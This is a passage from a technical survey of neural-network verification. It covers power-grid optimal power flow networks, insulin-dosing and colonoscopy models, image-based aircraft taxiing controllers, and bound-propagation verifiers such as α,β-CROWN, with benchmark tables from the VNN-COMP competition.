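Adding these gives y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. The relaxed problem reaches 3 at the input (1, 0), where each unit can output 1.5 with a = 0.75, but the real output there is 2. A bound of 3 is already tighter than the bound of 4 from adding each unit's separate maximum.

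To get the exact answer, the solver has to make each a a whole number. It does this by branch and bound, which fixes one variable at a time and solves the relaxed problem again:

| First unit | Second unit | Largest y |
|---|---|---|
| a1 fractional | a2 fractional | 3 |
| a1 = 0 | a2 fractional | 2 |
| a1 = 1 | a2 fractional | 3 |
| a1 = 1 | a2 = 0 | 2 |
| a1 = 1 | a2 = 1 | 2 |

As in Reluplex's search, the solver needs to split on the second unit only when the first is on. The output is at most 2 in every case, and the input (1, 0) produces 2, so the exact maximum is 2.

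The search is much slower if the bounds l and u are too wide. With bounds of −10 and 10, the encoding is still exact when a is a whole number, but the relaxed maximum rises from 3 to 11. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that the strength of the encoding depends heavily on these bounds.

Even the best l and u lose some information because they describe only the range of z, not how the inputs produce it. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) develops tighter encodings that use the inputs directly. In the two-neuron network, x1 is at most 1, so h1 cannot exceed 1 + x2 and h2 cannot exceed 1 − x2. Adding these limits gives y ≤ 2 without any branching.

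### The worst cases in simplified power flow

Venzke and colleagues used DC power flow, a common simplification that treats voltages as constant. The flow on each line is then a weighted sum of generation and load, so the problem stays linear.

They tested grids with 9 to 300 buses and let each load vary independently between 60% and 100% of its maximum. Each network had three hidden layers of 50 units. For each grid, they generated 100,000 combinations of loads and trained five networks on 80% of them. The table gives averages over the five networks, in megawatts. "In data" means the largest violation across the 100,000 combinations, and "worst case" means the solver's maximum over the whole range of loads.

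| Buses | Maximum total load | Generator limits: in data | Generator limits: worst case | Line limits: in data | Line limits: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 315 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 283 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 3.1 |
| 39 | 6,254 | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 | 1,251 | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 118 | 4,242 | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 162 | 7,239 | 228.0 | 1,563.3 | 180.0 | 974.1 |
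| 300 | 23,526 | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

On average, the worst case was 6.7 times the largest violation in the data, and for line limits on the 118-bus grid it was 32.7 times. Ordinary test scores would have been even more misleading, because the average generator violation on that grid's test data was about 8 MW, while the worst case was almost 1,000 MW, nearly a quarter of the maximum load.

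The worst cases lay at the edges of the load range. This helps explain why sampling missed them, since a random combination of 99 loads rarely has most of them near an edge at once. It also suggests training the network on a wider range of loads than it will face in use. For three of the grids, cutting 8 percentage points off each end of the range reduced every worst case to less than a fifth of its original size.

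The remedy is harder to apply at the highest loads, when the grid is under the most strain. To cover loads up to 100%, engineers would need training examples above 100%, where Venzke and colleagues found that the problem often has no solution.

The proof also has a gap. To speed up the solver, Venzke and colleagues took the units that were always on or always off in the data, more than half of the total, and fixed them in that state. But a unit that stays off for 100,000 samples could still switch on for some other input, and the solver leaves that input out of its search. The violations in the table are large enough to worry about either way, but the true worst case could be larger, and the zero for the 57-bus grid is not strictly proved. Engineers could close the gap by fixing a unit only when valid bounds on z show that it cannot switch, but this would probably leave more on-off variables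 and slow the solver.

Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) later tried to reduce the violations by adding the grid's equations to the training objective, in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*. Their networks had smaller worst-case violations than conventional networks.

### Full AC power flow

Real grids carry alternating current at varying voltages. Power depends on products of voltages and currents, so the equations are no longer linear, and encoding the neural network exactly is not enough. Giraud and colleagues compared two designs on grids with 57 to 793 buses.

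One network predicts the generator settings, and a conventional solver then calculates the voltages and line flows, which guarantees that supply matches demand. Because the solver works by repeated approximation, which standard verifiers cannot analyze, Giraud and colleagues could bound only the violations at the generators.

The other network predicts the voltage at every bus, and fixed formulas then give all the other quantities. A verifier can analyse these formulas together with the network. However, the predicted voltages may not deliver the power customers draw. On the 793-bus grid, one version met demand to within about 1% across the whole system, but only to about 85% on average at individual loads.

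They trained each design with and without a penalty on the worst-case violation, using a bounding method faster than the exact encoding. The table shows the voltage-predicting networks trained with the penalty. Values are in per unit (pu), meaning multiples of a reference value, which for voltage is the nominal voltage.

| Buses | Generator power: worst in test | Generator power: proven limit | Voltage: worst in test | Voltage: proven limit |
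|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 1.48 | 2.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 3.70 | 17.20 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.76 | 4.66 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

Giraud and colleagues describe this as the first complete verification of all the operating limits for networks of this kind. By "verification" they mean that they calculated the maximum possible size of each violation, not that the networks stayed within the limits. The 57-bus grid was the only one for which they proved that no line could be overloaded. On the largest grid, the calculated maximum allows a voltage to be outside its permitted range by up to 35% of the nominal value, which they accept may be too much for widespread use.

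The true worst case lies between the test result and the upper bound. The verifier stopped after 100 or 300 seconds, depending on the grid, and the nonlinear formulas kept some upper bounds loose even for very small load ranges.

The benefit of the penalty is difficult to judge. On the 793-bus grid, it reduced the ceiling for generator power from 3,820 to 4.66, but the worst violation in testing was 0.75 without the penalty and 0.76 with it. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making the network easier to bound rather than improving its behavior.

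### How verifiers fare on ml4acopf

The yearly verification competition includes a set of AC power flow problems called ml4acopf, designed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory. The set has nine networks and 69 problems. Each network contains a ReLU part that predicts the solution, followed by extra layers that calculate how much the prediction violates a limit. Those layers use sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids, so a verifier that handles only ReLU units cannot solve the problems.

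The specifications cover four kinds of constraint: the balance of power at each bus, line flows, generator output and voltage. The 2026 results were:

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 98.6% |
| Vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 95.7% |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 69.6% |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 58.0% |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 27.5% |

The gap between these five tools is much wider here than on the aircraft networks, where each solved at least 95% of the problems. The designers had adjusted the problems until a simple attack found no counterexamples, so this kind of testing had missed the six counterexamples that three of the tools found.

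These are easier questions than the ones Giraud and colleagues tried to answer. According to Ladner and colleagues, each problem takes a load profile with a known solution, and the tool must determine whether the violation stays within a tolerance when the profile changes by a limited amount. The designers acknowledge that the changes do not exactly match physical laws. A score of 98.6% shows that the best tools can handle the equations, but an operator would need proofs that cover the whole range of loads.

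### Checking each output instead

An operator can also check each proposed setting just before using it. With the simplified equations, this means finding the line flows with one matrix multiplication and comparing them with the limits. With the full equations, a program has to solve a power flow problem, which is much easier than optimal power flow because the generator settings are fixed and only the resulting voltages and flows are unknown.

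Giraud and colleagues' results indicate how much such a check would slow a network down. Their generator-predicting network runs a power flow solver every time and is still 40 to 140 times as fast as full optimisation. The voltage-predicting network is thousands of times as fast, which could matter to a planner screening millions of scenarios, but a 40-fold speed-up is probably enough for an operator who sends out new settings every few minutes.

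A run-time check can also handle conditions that a proof leaves out. Venzke and colleagues assume a fixed grid layout, so their results don't apply when a line is out of service. A run-time check can use the current layout and loads, even if the loads are outside the range used in training. Neither approach helps if the operator's model of the grid is wrong.

If a setting fails the check, the operator can use the conventional optimiser instead or correct the setting. *Improving Learned AC-OPF Feasibility under Distribution Shift with PF-in-the-Loop Correction* (2026) found that three leading methods made no use of the power flow that results from their predictions. Adding a correction step that used this power flow brought many more settings within the limits in four kinds of unfamiliar conditions, and took modest extra time. For small sources such as solar panels and batteries, *Real-Time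 Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) presents a method that moves each output to one that satisfies the limits, without calling a solver, in about the time the network itself takes to run.

Those who want bounds proven before deployment can reply that a check finds a bad setting only when the operator already needs a good one. If failures cluster at peak demand, the slow optimiser has to take over when there is least time to run it. Giraud and colleagues add that a proven upper bound covers rare combinations of loads that testing would miss. They also note that software can cut a generator setting back to its limit, but cannot do this for voltages and line flows, which follow from the physics of the grid.

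Cutting back one generator means another has to make up the difference. In the simplified model, one designated generator does this, and that generator had the worst violation in 18 of Venzke and colleagues' 35 networks.

The case for calculating bounds during development, when engineers can still retrain the network on the loads that cause the worst violations, is stronger than the case for relying on them during operation. On the 30-bus grid, an operator could allow for the worst overload of 3.1 MW by keeping that much capacity free on each line. On the 118-bus grid, the operator would have to keep 511 MW free on each line, and so would need the run-time check anyway.

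## Medical devices: insulin dosing and colonoscopy navigation

Medicine has fewer numerical limits that can be copied straight into a specification, the way a power line's rated limit can. Anyone verifying a medical network therefore first has to express knowledge about the body as inequalities. Two research groups have done this, one for networks that predict blood glucose and the other for networks that steer a camera through the colon. In both studies, most of the networks violated the inequalities, including some that did as well as any in ordinary tests.

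### A rule about insulin

People with type 1 diabetes cannot make insulin, the hormone that lets cells take up glucose from the blood, so they must inject or infuse it. Too little insulin leaves blood glucose high, which damages organs over the years. Too much can lower it enough to cause a coma or death. An artificial pancreas automates the dosing with a sensor that measures glucose, a program that predicts future levels, and a pump that delivers insulin.

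Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020), in *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, studied small ReLU networks for the prediction step. Each network takes seven glucose readings and seven insulin readings from the past 30 minutes and predicts glucose 60 minutes ahead. The training data came from a clinical trial and averaged 38 days of records per person.

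All else being equal, more insulin must never raise the predicted glucose. This is a monotonicity rule like the one in credit scoring, but in the decreasing direction. A network can learn the opposite even from accurate records, because people often take a large dose just before a meal. The meal raises glucose, and the insulin takes 60 to 120 minutes to bring it down, so a 60-minute forecast may end before the insulin's effect shows. A network with no input for meals can then attribute the rise to the insulin. Kushner and colleagues left out stretches of data in which a meal fell between the readings and the predicted time, but meal records are often unreliable.

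### Checking the rule with two copies

To check the rule, Kushner and colleagues placed two copies of a network side by side. Both copies receive the same inputs, except that one insulin dose is up to 0.1 units higher in the second copy. A mixed-integer solver, using the kind of encoding described for power grids, then looks for the largest value of

z = (prediction with more insulin) − (prediction with less insulin)

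If the largest z is 0 or less, no increase of up to 0.1 units can raise the prediction. Larger increases cannot raise it either, since they are made up of small ones.

In the two-neuron network, let x2 be the insulin dose and y the predicted glucose. At (0, 0.5), y is 0.5. Raising x2 by 0.1 raises y to 0.6, so z reaches 0.1 and the network violates the rule.

The solver also needs limits on its inputs, or it will find counterexamples that no patient could produce. Kushner and colleagues limited glucose to between 40 and 400 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), the range of the sensor, and its change over five minutes to 25 mg/dL. They allowed the dose being tested to be up to 5 units but limited the other six to 0.1 units each, because two large doses within half an hour are unusual. The check therefore doesn't cover a patient who forgets having taken a dose and takes it again.

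They tested three designs, and the table compares them with a forecast that glucose will simply stay where it is.

| Model | Typical error (mg/dL) | Predictions within 20% | Insulin rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: two layers of eight units | 46 | 63% | broken |
| Split: separate first-layer units for glucose and insulin | 47 | 62% | broken |
| Split, with restricted weights | 46 | 61% | proved |
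| No change from current glucose | 56 | 58% | – |

The networks' prediction errors did not indicate which ones would break the rule. The split network had the largest violation. An extra 0.1 units of insulin, given 15 minutes before the latest reading, could raise its glucose prediction by about 25 mg/dL.

The solver's first counterexample had a glucose pattern that patients rarely show, so the fault might not have mattered in practice. Kushner and colleagues repeated the check with 10,800 glucose histories from the trial, varying only the insulin. The largest violations were nearly the same. In one history, glucose had fallen from 81 to 43 mg/dL, far below 70, the threshold for low blood sugar. The split network predicted 181 an hour later, and 208 if the patient had received 0.1 units more insulin. The last drop in that history, from 72 to 43 in five minutes, exceeds the limit of 25, so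 the sensor may have been wrong, but a dosing program would have had to act on the same reading.

### How a reversed prediction leads to an overdose

*Robust Data-Driven Control of Artificial Pancreas Systems using Neural Networks* (Dutta, Kushner and Sankaranarayanan, 2018) describes a controller that uses networks of this kind to set insulin doses in real time. Broadly, such a controller uses the model to predict the results of possible doses and chooses the dose with the best predicted result.

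When a patient's glucose is heading too low, a controller with a correct model gives no insulin, because any insulin would make the forecast worse. If the model has the effect reversed, it predicts that extra insulin will bring glucose back to normal, so the controller delivers more to a patient who already has too much. The pump cannot remove insulin it has delivered, and when Kushner and colleagues wrote, commercial devices could not deliver glucagon, the hormone that raises glucose. The patient would have had to notice the problem and drink something sugary.

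The violations were smaller when glucose was high and larger when it was normal or low, which is when an overdose does the most harm. The training data may explain this. Only 6% of the glucose readings were low, while high readings are often followed by a correcting dose and then a fall, from which a network can learn that insulin lowers glucose.

### Building the rule into the network

The design that passed restricts the signs of the weights. Insulin feeds its own first-layer units through weights that are never positive, and no weight after the first layer is negative. Whenever a training step produces a weight with the wrong sign, the program sets it to 0. A ReLU unit never turns an increase into a decrease, so more insulin can only lower the prediction or leave it unchanged. In the two-neuron network, the restriction would remove x2 from the first unit, which gives

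y = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

and this never rises with x2.

The design itself guarantees the rule, without a solver. The solver was more useful for the other two networks, where it found a fault that did not show in the accuracy figures. Kushner and colleagues conclude that it is hard to guarantee monotonicity over a wide range of inputs without building it into the network.

However, a network that ignored insulin would pass the same check, because its prediction would never rise. The restricted network did react less to insulin than the other two. If a model underestimates the effect of insulin, a controller will calculate a larger dose to bring glucose down, and the patient may again get too much. The two-copy check could rule this out by requiring a minimum fall for each extra unit. Choosing that minimum is difficult because insulin sensitivity varies between people and over time.

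The check is also open-loop, meaning it covers one prediction rather than hours of dosing. Two later projects used such proofs as part of a larger argument. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) verified properties of another glucose network as evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The data came from 30 simulated patients, and the network had only two layers of eight units because larger networks are harder to verify. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman et al. (2026) checked a drug-dosing network with the verifier Marabou. They used an interactive theorem prover, which checks mathematical arguments step by step, for problems they considered beyond such verifiers, including differences between patients and open-ended treatment.

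### Steering a colonoscope

During a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible camera through the colon to look for early signs of cancer. The procedure can be painful, and the instrument can perforate the colon wall. Researchers are developing robotic versions that steer themselves, usually towards the darkest part of the image, where the passage is deepest. At a sharp bend, this can lead the camera into the inner wall.

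Corsi, Marzari and colleagues at the University of Verona used trial and error to train networks to steer a colonoscope in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (2023). They divided each camera image into a four-by-four grid and gave the network the average brightness of each square, from 0 to 1. The trained network, called a policy, chooses one of five actions: turn up, down, left or right, or keep straight. During training, it received a reward for reaching the end of a simulated colon and a small penalty for touching the wall.

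The safety properties treat brightness as a sign that a wall is close, because the camera carries its own light. One property forbids the policy from turning up when the squares along the top edge all have values between 0.8 and 1 and the rest have values between 0 and 0.6. The other three apply the same rule to the bottom, left and right. None of them specifies what the policy should do instead, because Corsi and colleagues wanted to leave it free to find good routes.

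With these ranges, none of the four properties covers an image in which one square has a brightness of 0.7. They also don't cover an image that is bright along both the top and the left, which could easily occur in a bend.

### Three policies out of 300

Corsi and colleagues compared PPO, a standard training method, with L-PPO, a version that also trains the policy to keep contact with the wall below a set limit. They trained 5,000 policies from different random starting points, kept the 300 with the best success rates and fewest collisions, and ran a verifier on them. The table gives results for 300 policies from each method.

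| Property | PPO policies that broke it | L-PPO policies that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Wall above: do not turn up | 300 | 221 |
| Wall below: do not turn down | 246 | 198 |
| Wall on the left: do not turn left | 80 | 53 |
| Wall on the right: do not turn right | 167 | 161 |
| **Policies that satisfied all four** | **0** | **3** |

Only 1% of the L-PPO policies passed, and none of the PPO policies did. Yet both methods had a 100% success rate at reaching the end of all four simulated colons. Corsi and colleagues suggest that every PPO policy failed the first property because training rarely produced images with a bright upper edge. In one counterexample, changing the brightness of a single square by 0.18 switched a policy from a safe action to turning towards the wall. Most of the places where one PPO policy broke the rules inside a simulated colon were at sharp bends.

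They then used the verifier to choose a policy, keeping only the three that passed. Training hundreds of networks and keeping the few that pass may look like relying on luck, and Le and Cao (2026) give some reason for this worry in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*. They trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. All had an accuracy of about 99.5%, but the share of 100 test images for which a verifier could prove robustness averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across the ten networks. They argue against picking the best network, because its advantage may not carry over to new images.

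This objection is weaker for the colonoscopy policies. Le and Cao's proofs each cover the images close to one particular image, while the four properties cover every image in a region, so the proof for a chosen policy holds no matter how many others failed. Luck matters more for images that the properties don't cover. A policy that happened to pass at a brightness of 0.8 may have learned nothing general about walls, and could still turn towards one at 0.7.

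### Counting the violations

A verdict of "broken" covers both a policy that fails on one image in a billion and one that fails on half of them. It gives an engineer no way to rank the 300 PPO policies that broke the first property. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, therefore define the violation rate:

violation rate = (inputs in the region that break the property) / (all inputs in the region)

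They count inputs on a fine grid. For continuous inputs, the rate is the share of the region's volume where the property fails. In the two-neuron network, the claims "y is at most 1.5" and "y is at most 1.9" are both false over the square, but the first fails on 14.1% of it and the second on 2.6%.

An ordinary verifier can find the rate by checking whether any input in a region breaks the property and whether any satisfies it. The region's rate is 0% if no input breaks the property and 100% if none satisfies it. Otherwise the program splits the region in two and repeats the checks on each part. For "y is at most 1.5", the program can split the square at x1 = 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The part with x1 below 0.5 contains no violations, and the strip with x1 above 0.75 contains only violations, apart from points on its edge. These three splits show that the rate is between 12.5% and 25%, and further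 splits narrow the range.

Exact counting soon becomes too slow, because it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT problem. Marzari and colleagues' faster method, CountingProVe, keeps one half at random after each split, counts the violations in the small piece that remains, and scales the result back up. The scaled figure is right on average but can be too high by chance, so the program divides it by a safety factor, such as 2. The result then averages half the true rate, so it can exceed the true rate at most half the time. The lowest figure from ten runs has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of being too high, and it serves as a lower limit on the violation rate. Applying the same method to the inputs that satisfy the property gives an upper limit, which matters more for safety.

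A rate can guide training as well as rank networks. Marzari's 2026 thesis, *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, uses an estimated rate as a penalty while training robots to navigate, and reports fewer unsafe actions than with the usual collision penalties. The colonoscopy study reports which policies passed, but not how badly the others failed.

Marzari and colleagues suggest reading the rate as the probability of an unsafe action, which is correct only if every input in the region is equally likely. Real camera images are not spread evenly across the region, since neighbouring squares tend to have similar brightness, and a policy with a low rate could still fail on the images that occur at bends. The glucose study handled this problem better by repeating its check on histories from real patients. It also measured the size of the violations,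 which a rate does not show.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) applies a similar idea to networks that classify medical images. It estimates how likely a decision is to stay the same under a random, realistic disturbance, and argues that this is more practical than checking the worst case. The estimate comes from samples, so it is not a proof. If 3,000 random disturbances leave a decision unchanged, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 would change it. That may be enough for scanner noise, but not for a deliberate attack.

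### What the FDA asks for

Neither study reports using its networks on patients. Kushner and colleagues worked with recorded data, and in 2026 Marzari still described the colonoscopy system as a simulation.

To sell either system in the United States, a manufacturer would need evidence about patients as well as about the network. For software that adjusts insulin automatically, FDA rules require clinical data that represent its intended users and the conditions in which they will use it. Kushner and colleagues note that, for earlier testing of new closed-loop controllers, the FDA accepts one simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal trials.

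In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in general. It recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its training data, test the model on separate data, and report results for relevant groups of patients. It also covers monitoring performance after a device goes on sale, and lists inputs designed to deceive a model among the security risks. The draft does not call for a formal proof, though a manufacturer could submit one as supporting evidence.

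A proof might be most useful when a manufacturer updates a network. Under separate FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can get approval in advance for specified changes, such as retraining on new data. Retraining can introduce a fault without affecting accuracy, as the glucose networks show. A manufacturer could therefore commit to rerunning the two-copy check after every update and releasing the new network only if it passes.

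## Cameras that guide aircraft on runways and taxiways

Researchers have trained networks to steer an aircraft down a runway using a camera on its wing, and others to find the runway during landing. These networks are much harder to verify than the collision avoidance networks because they take hundreds or thousands of pixels as input instead of five numbers. The specification is also harder to write, because someone has to define which images the proof should cover.

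### Why runway images have no formula

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Katz, Corso and colleagues set out to prove that a network keeps a taxiing aircraft on the runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, the first author of *Reluplex*.) They describe the aircraft by its distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. An engineer can easily write a range for each, such as −10 to 10 metres for p.

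The network estimates p and θ from a camera image, which software has already shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A precondition on these 128 pixel values is much harder to write than one on p and θ. If every pixel can take any value, nearly all the permitted images are static, and the verifier will probably find a counterexample among them. If the precondition is too narrow, the proof doesn't cover some of the images that the camera will take.

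The right precondition is somewhere in between, but writing it would mean defining, pixel by pixel, every image that looks like a runway. Even one position produces many images, because the light changes, tyres leave skid marks, and the centreline dashes move through the image as the aircraft rolls forward.

### Changes around one photograph

Engineers usually verify local robustness instead. They take a real image and let every pixel change by a small amount, which gives a box of inputs that any verifier can handle. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a paper on data sets for automated landing, credits Kouvaros and colleagues with robustness guarantees for networks that find keypoints in an image. Software then calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from those keypoints.

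An earlier study of the taxiing network searched for sequences of small pixel changes that would steer the aircraft off the runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues point out that failing to find such a sequence doesn't prove that none exists, and that small pixel changes don't represent skid marks or changes in lighting.

A more realistic option is to vary the camera's position. A homography is a formula for how the picture of a flat surface changes when the camera moves or turns. A runway is nearly flat, so a few numbers can describe a change of viewpoint that alters thousands of pixels. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) uses homographies to check a network that decides whether a runway is in view.

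The designers shrank all images to 32 by 32 pixels to suit current verifiers. An image counted as showing a runway if the runway filled more than 25 of the 1,024 pixels, and as showing none if it filled less than one. The designers left out the images in between, which probably include many of distant runways, the hardest to see. They also drew the test cases only from images that the network already classified correctly.

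The permitted camera movements can be tiny. In one problem set from the yearly verification competition, an indoor robot's camera shifts by, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the specification gives each pixel its own range of values over the movement. The resulting box contains every combination of values in those ranges, including images that no camera movement could produce, and larger movements would add many more such images.

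### A network that draws the runway

In place of the missing formula, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a second network, called a generator, which produces the image the camera would capture from a given position. They connected its output to the input of the network that steers the aircraft. The combined network's four inputs are p, θ and two values for anything else that changes the image, mainly the aircraft's distance along the runway. Each input has a simple range, so the engineer can now write the precondition.

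The researchers trained the generator as part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another is trained to distinguish them from the training images. The 10,000 training images came from a flight simulator and showed a 200-metre stretch of one runway at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Because most verifiers needed a simple ReLU network, the researchers then trained one with four hidden layers of 256 units to reproduce the first generator's images.

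The steering rule is fixed: the angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ, using the network's estimates of p and θ. The proof that the aircraft stays on the runway has four steps:

1. Divide the ranges of p and θ into 128 parts each. This gives 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce.
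3. From these angles and the equations of motion, work out every cell the aircraft could occupy one step later.
4. Mark the cells more than 10 metres from the centreline, where the aircraft has left the runway. Then mark every cell that could lead to a marked one, and repeat until no new cells appear.

Any cell still unmarked is safe. The unmarked cells covered every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error was reasonably small. In the marked cells on the runway, the aircraft was near the edge and pointing outwards, where it probably has no room to turn. A marked cell may still be safe, because step 3 rounds outwards and includes some movements that cannot happen.

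They also worked forwards from all starting points within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of the right heading. After 16 seconds, the set of possible states had shrunk to a small region near the centre, and the aircraft stays there from then on. This is a closed-loop proof for a network that takes images as input, and checking single photographs could not provide one.

### What the drawn images leave out

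The guarantee holds for the images that the generator can produce. To measure how well these match the training images, Katz, Corso and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. This revealed that one generator had failed because it produced only images of the stretches between centreline dashes. The generator they chose matched the training images more closely, but not exactly, and the remaining differences could affect the steering network's output.

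They also changed the specification after seeing the first results. The generator often produced odd artefacts when the extra inputs were near the ends of their range, so they cut the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This was reasonable, since a real camera would not produce the artefacts, and they report that the generated images still matched the training images almost as well. But the change shows how much the proof depends on choices about the generator. They left other weather and times of day for future work.

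Scaling up to the original camera images is also difficult. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), they are 200 by 360 pixels in colour, or 216,000 values, compared with 128 in the version used for the proof. To reduce the outward rounding, the paper joins the aircraft's motion to the two networks and analyses several time steps as one larger network.

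*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests a newer kind of image model on taxiing and on emergency braking, in which a car estimates the distance ahead from a front-facing camera. The paper describes only the braking problem as still open. It compares a generated image with a real one from the same state by checking whether the perception network estimates the same distance from both. This seems a better test than pixel distance, because differences between images do no harm if they don't change the network's estimate.

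Another approach is to calculate the image from geometry, as *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) does to estimate a camera's position. Geometry suits runway markings better than clouds or wet tarmac. Katz, Corso and colleagues had argued that complicated real scenes often have no exact geometric link between position and image.

### Bounding a larger network

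Image networks can have thousands of units that may switch on or off, far too many to check every combination. The leading verifiers therefore calculate quick bounds on the output and search only where the bounds are too loose.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice. In the two-neuron network it gives the loose bound of 4, because it ignores that both units share the same inputs.

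Linear bound propagation writes its bounds as linear formulas in the inputs. If a ReLU can switch on or off, the method bounds its output between two straight lines, and the upper line is the sloping top edge of the triangle relaxation. For a weighted sum z between −2 and 2, that line is (z + 2)/2, so the two-neuron network again has y ≤ x1 + 2, which is at most 3. Bound propagation needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very quickly, so it can handle much larger networks than a linear program can.

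A bound of 3 is not enough to prove that y is at most 2.5. Branch and bound closes the gap as it did for power grids, but the verifier now recalculates the linear bounds in each case:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Below 2.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | x1 + 2 | 3 | no |
| First unit off | (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 2 | yes |
| First unit on | x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2 + 2)/2 | 3 | no |
| First on, second off | x1 + x2 | 2 | yes |
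| First on, second on | 2·x1 | 2 | yes |

Only the case where the first unit is on needs a second split. Both resulting parts have a bound of 2, which completes the proof.

In a large network, the choice of which unit to split can determine whether the search finishes in seconds or runs out of time. Davis et al. (2026) study lookahead, in which the verifier tries several splits before committing to one. They report consistent speed-ups in two verifiers, Marabou and α,β-CROWN, and find that the trial splits also produce facts that shorten the rest of the search.

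### What α,β-CROWN adds

α,β-CROWN builds on a linear bound method called CROWN. The α stands for the slope of the lower line. When a unit can switch, its output is at least α·z for any α between 0 and 1, so the program can choose the slope that gives the best bound. Take the claim that y is at least −0.5. With α = 1 for both units, the bound is y ≥ 2·x1, which can be as low as −2, and the claim remains unproved. With α = 0, the bound is y ≥ 0, which proves it without a split. The program improves α step by step, and because every α in the range gives a valid bound, it can stop at any time without risking a false proof.

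The β brings in what the program learns from a split. If both units of the example are on, y = 2·x1. Over the whole square, that formula can be as low as −2. But both units are on only where x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are at least 0, so subtracting multiples of them from the formula gives a valid lower bound:

y ≥ 2·x1 − β1·(x1 + x2) − β2·(x1 − x2), with β1 and β2 at least 0

With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound rises to 0. A linear program would also find this bound, but α,β-CROWN finds it with the same fast matrix operations and processes many cases at once on a graphics processor.

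According to Kaulen and colleagues, the program also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that the real network always satisfies but the relaxation does not. It can also pass small networks to a mixed-integer solver.

A newer part comes from Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, in *Clip-and-Verify*. It uses linear bounds to discard inputs that cannot break the specification. In the example, y ≤ x1 + 2 means that y can exceed 2.5 only where x1 is above 0.5, so the program can ignore three quarters of the square. In the remaining strip, both weighted sums lie between −0.5 and 2, which lowers the upper lines and gives

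y ≤ 1.6·x1 + 0.8

This is at most 2.4, so we can now prove that y is at most 2.5 without splitting any units. α,β-CROWN's developers report that clipping cut the running time by more than half in one application, which involved networks that certify a controller's stability.

### The verification competition

The yearly competition, VNN-COMP, began in 2020 and has used standardised hardware since 2021. Seven tools completed the 2025 edition, whose main track had 2,699 problems in 16 sets.

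| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Sets entered | Main approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 16 | linear bounds, branch and bound |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 16 | case splits that learn from contradictions |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 15 | bounds with slanted boxes (zonotopes) |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 14 | zonotopes, splitting inputs and units |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 15 | polytopes carried from layer to layer |
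| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 11 | polytopes carried from layer to layer |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 1,439 | 9 | sampling, without proof |

The best tool on each set gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion, so a tool can score 100 on a set while leaving many of its problems unsolved. The next table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the sets. The last two sets come from the extended track, which the organisers scored separately.

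| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 433 | 647 | 100% |
| Small images (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
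| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
| Small transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

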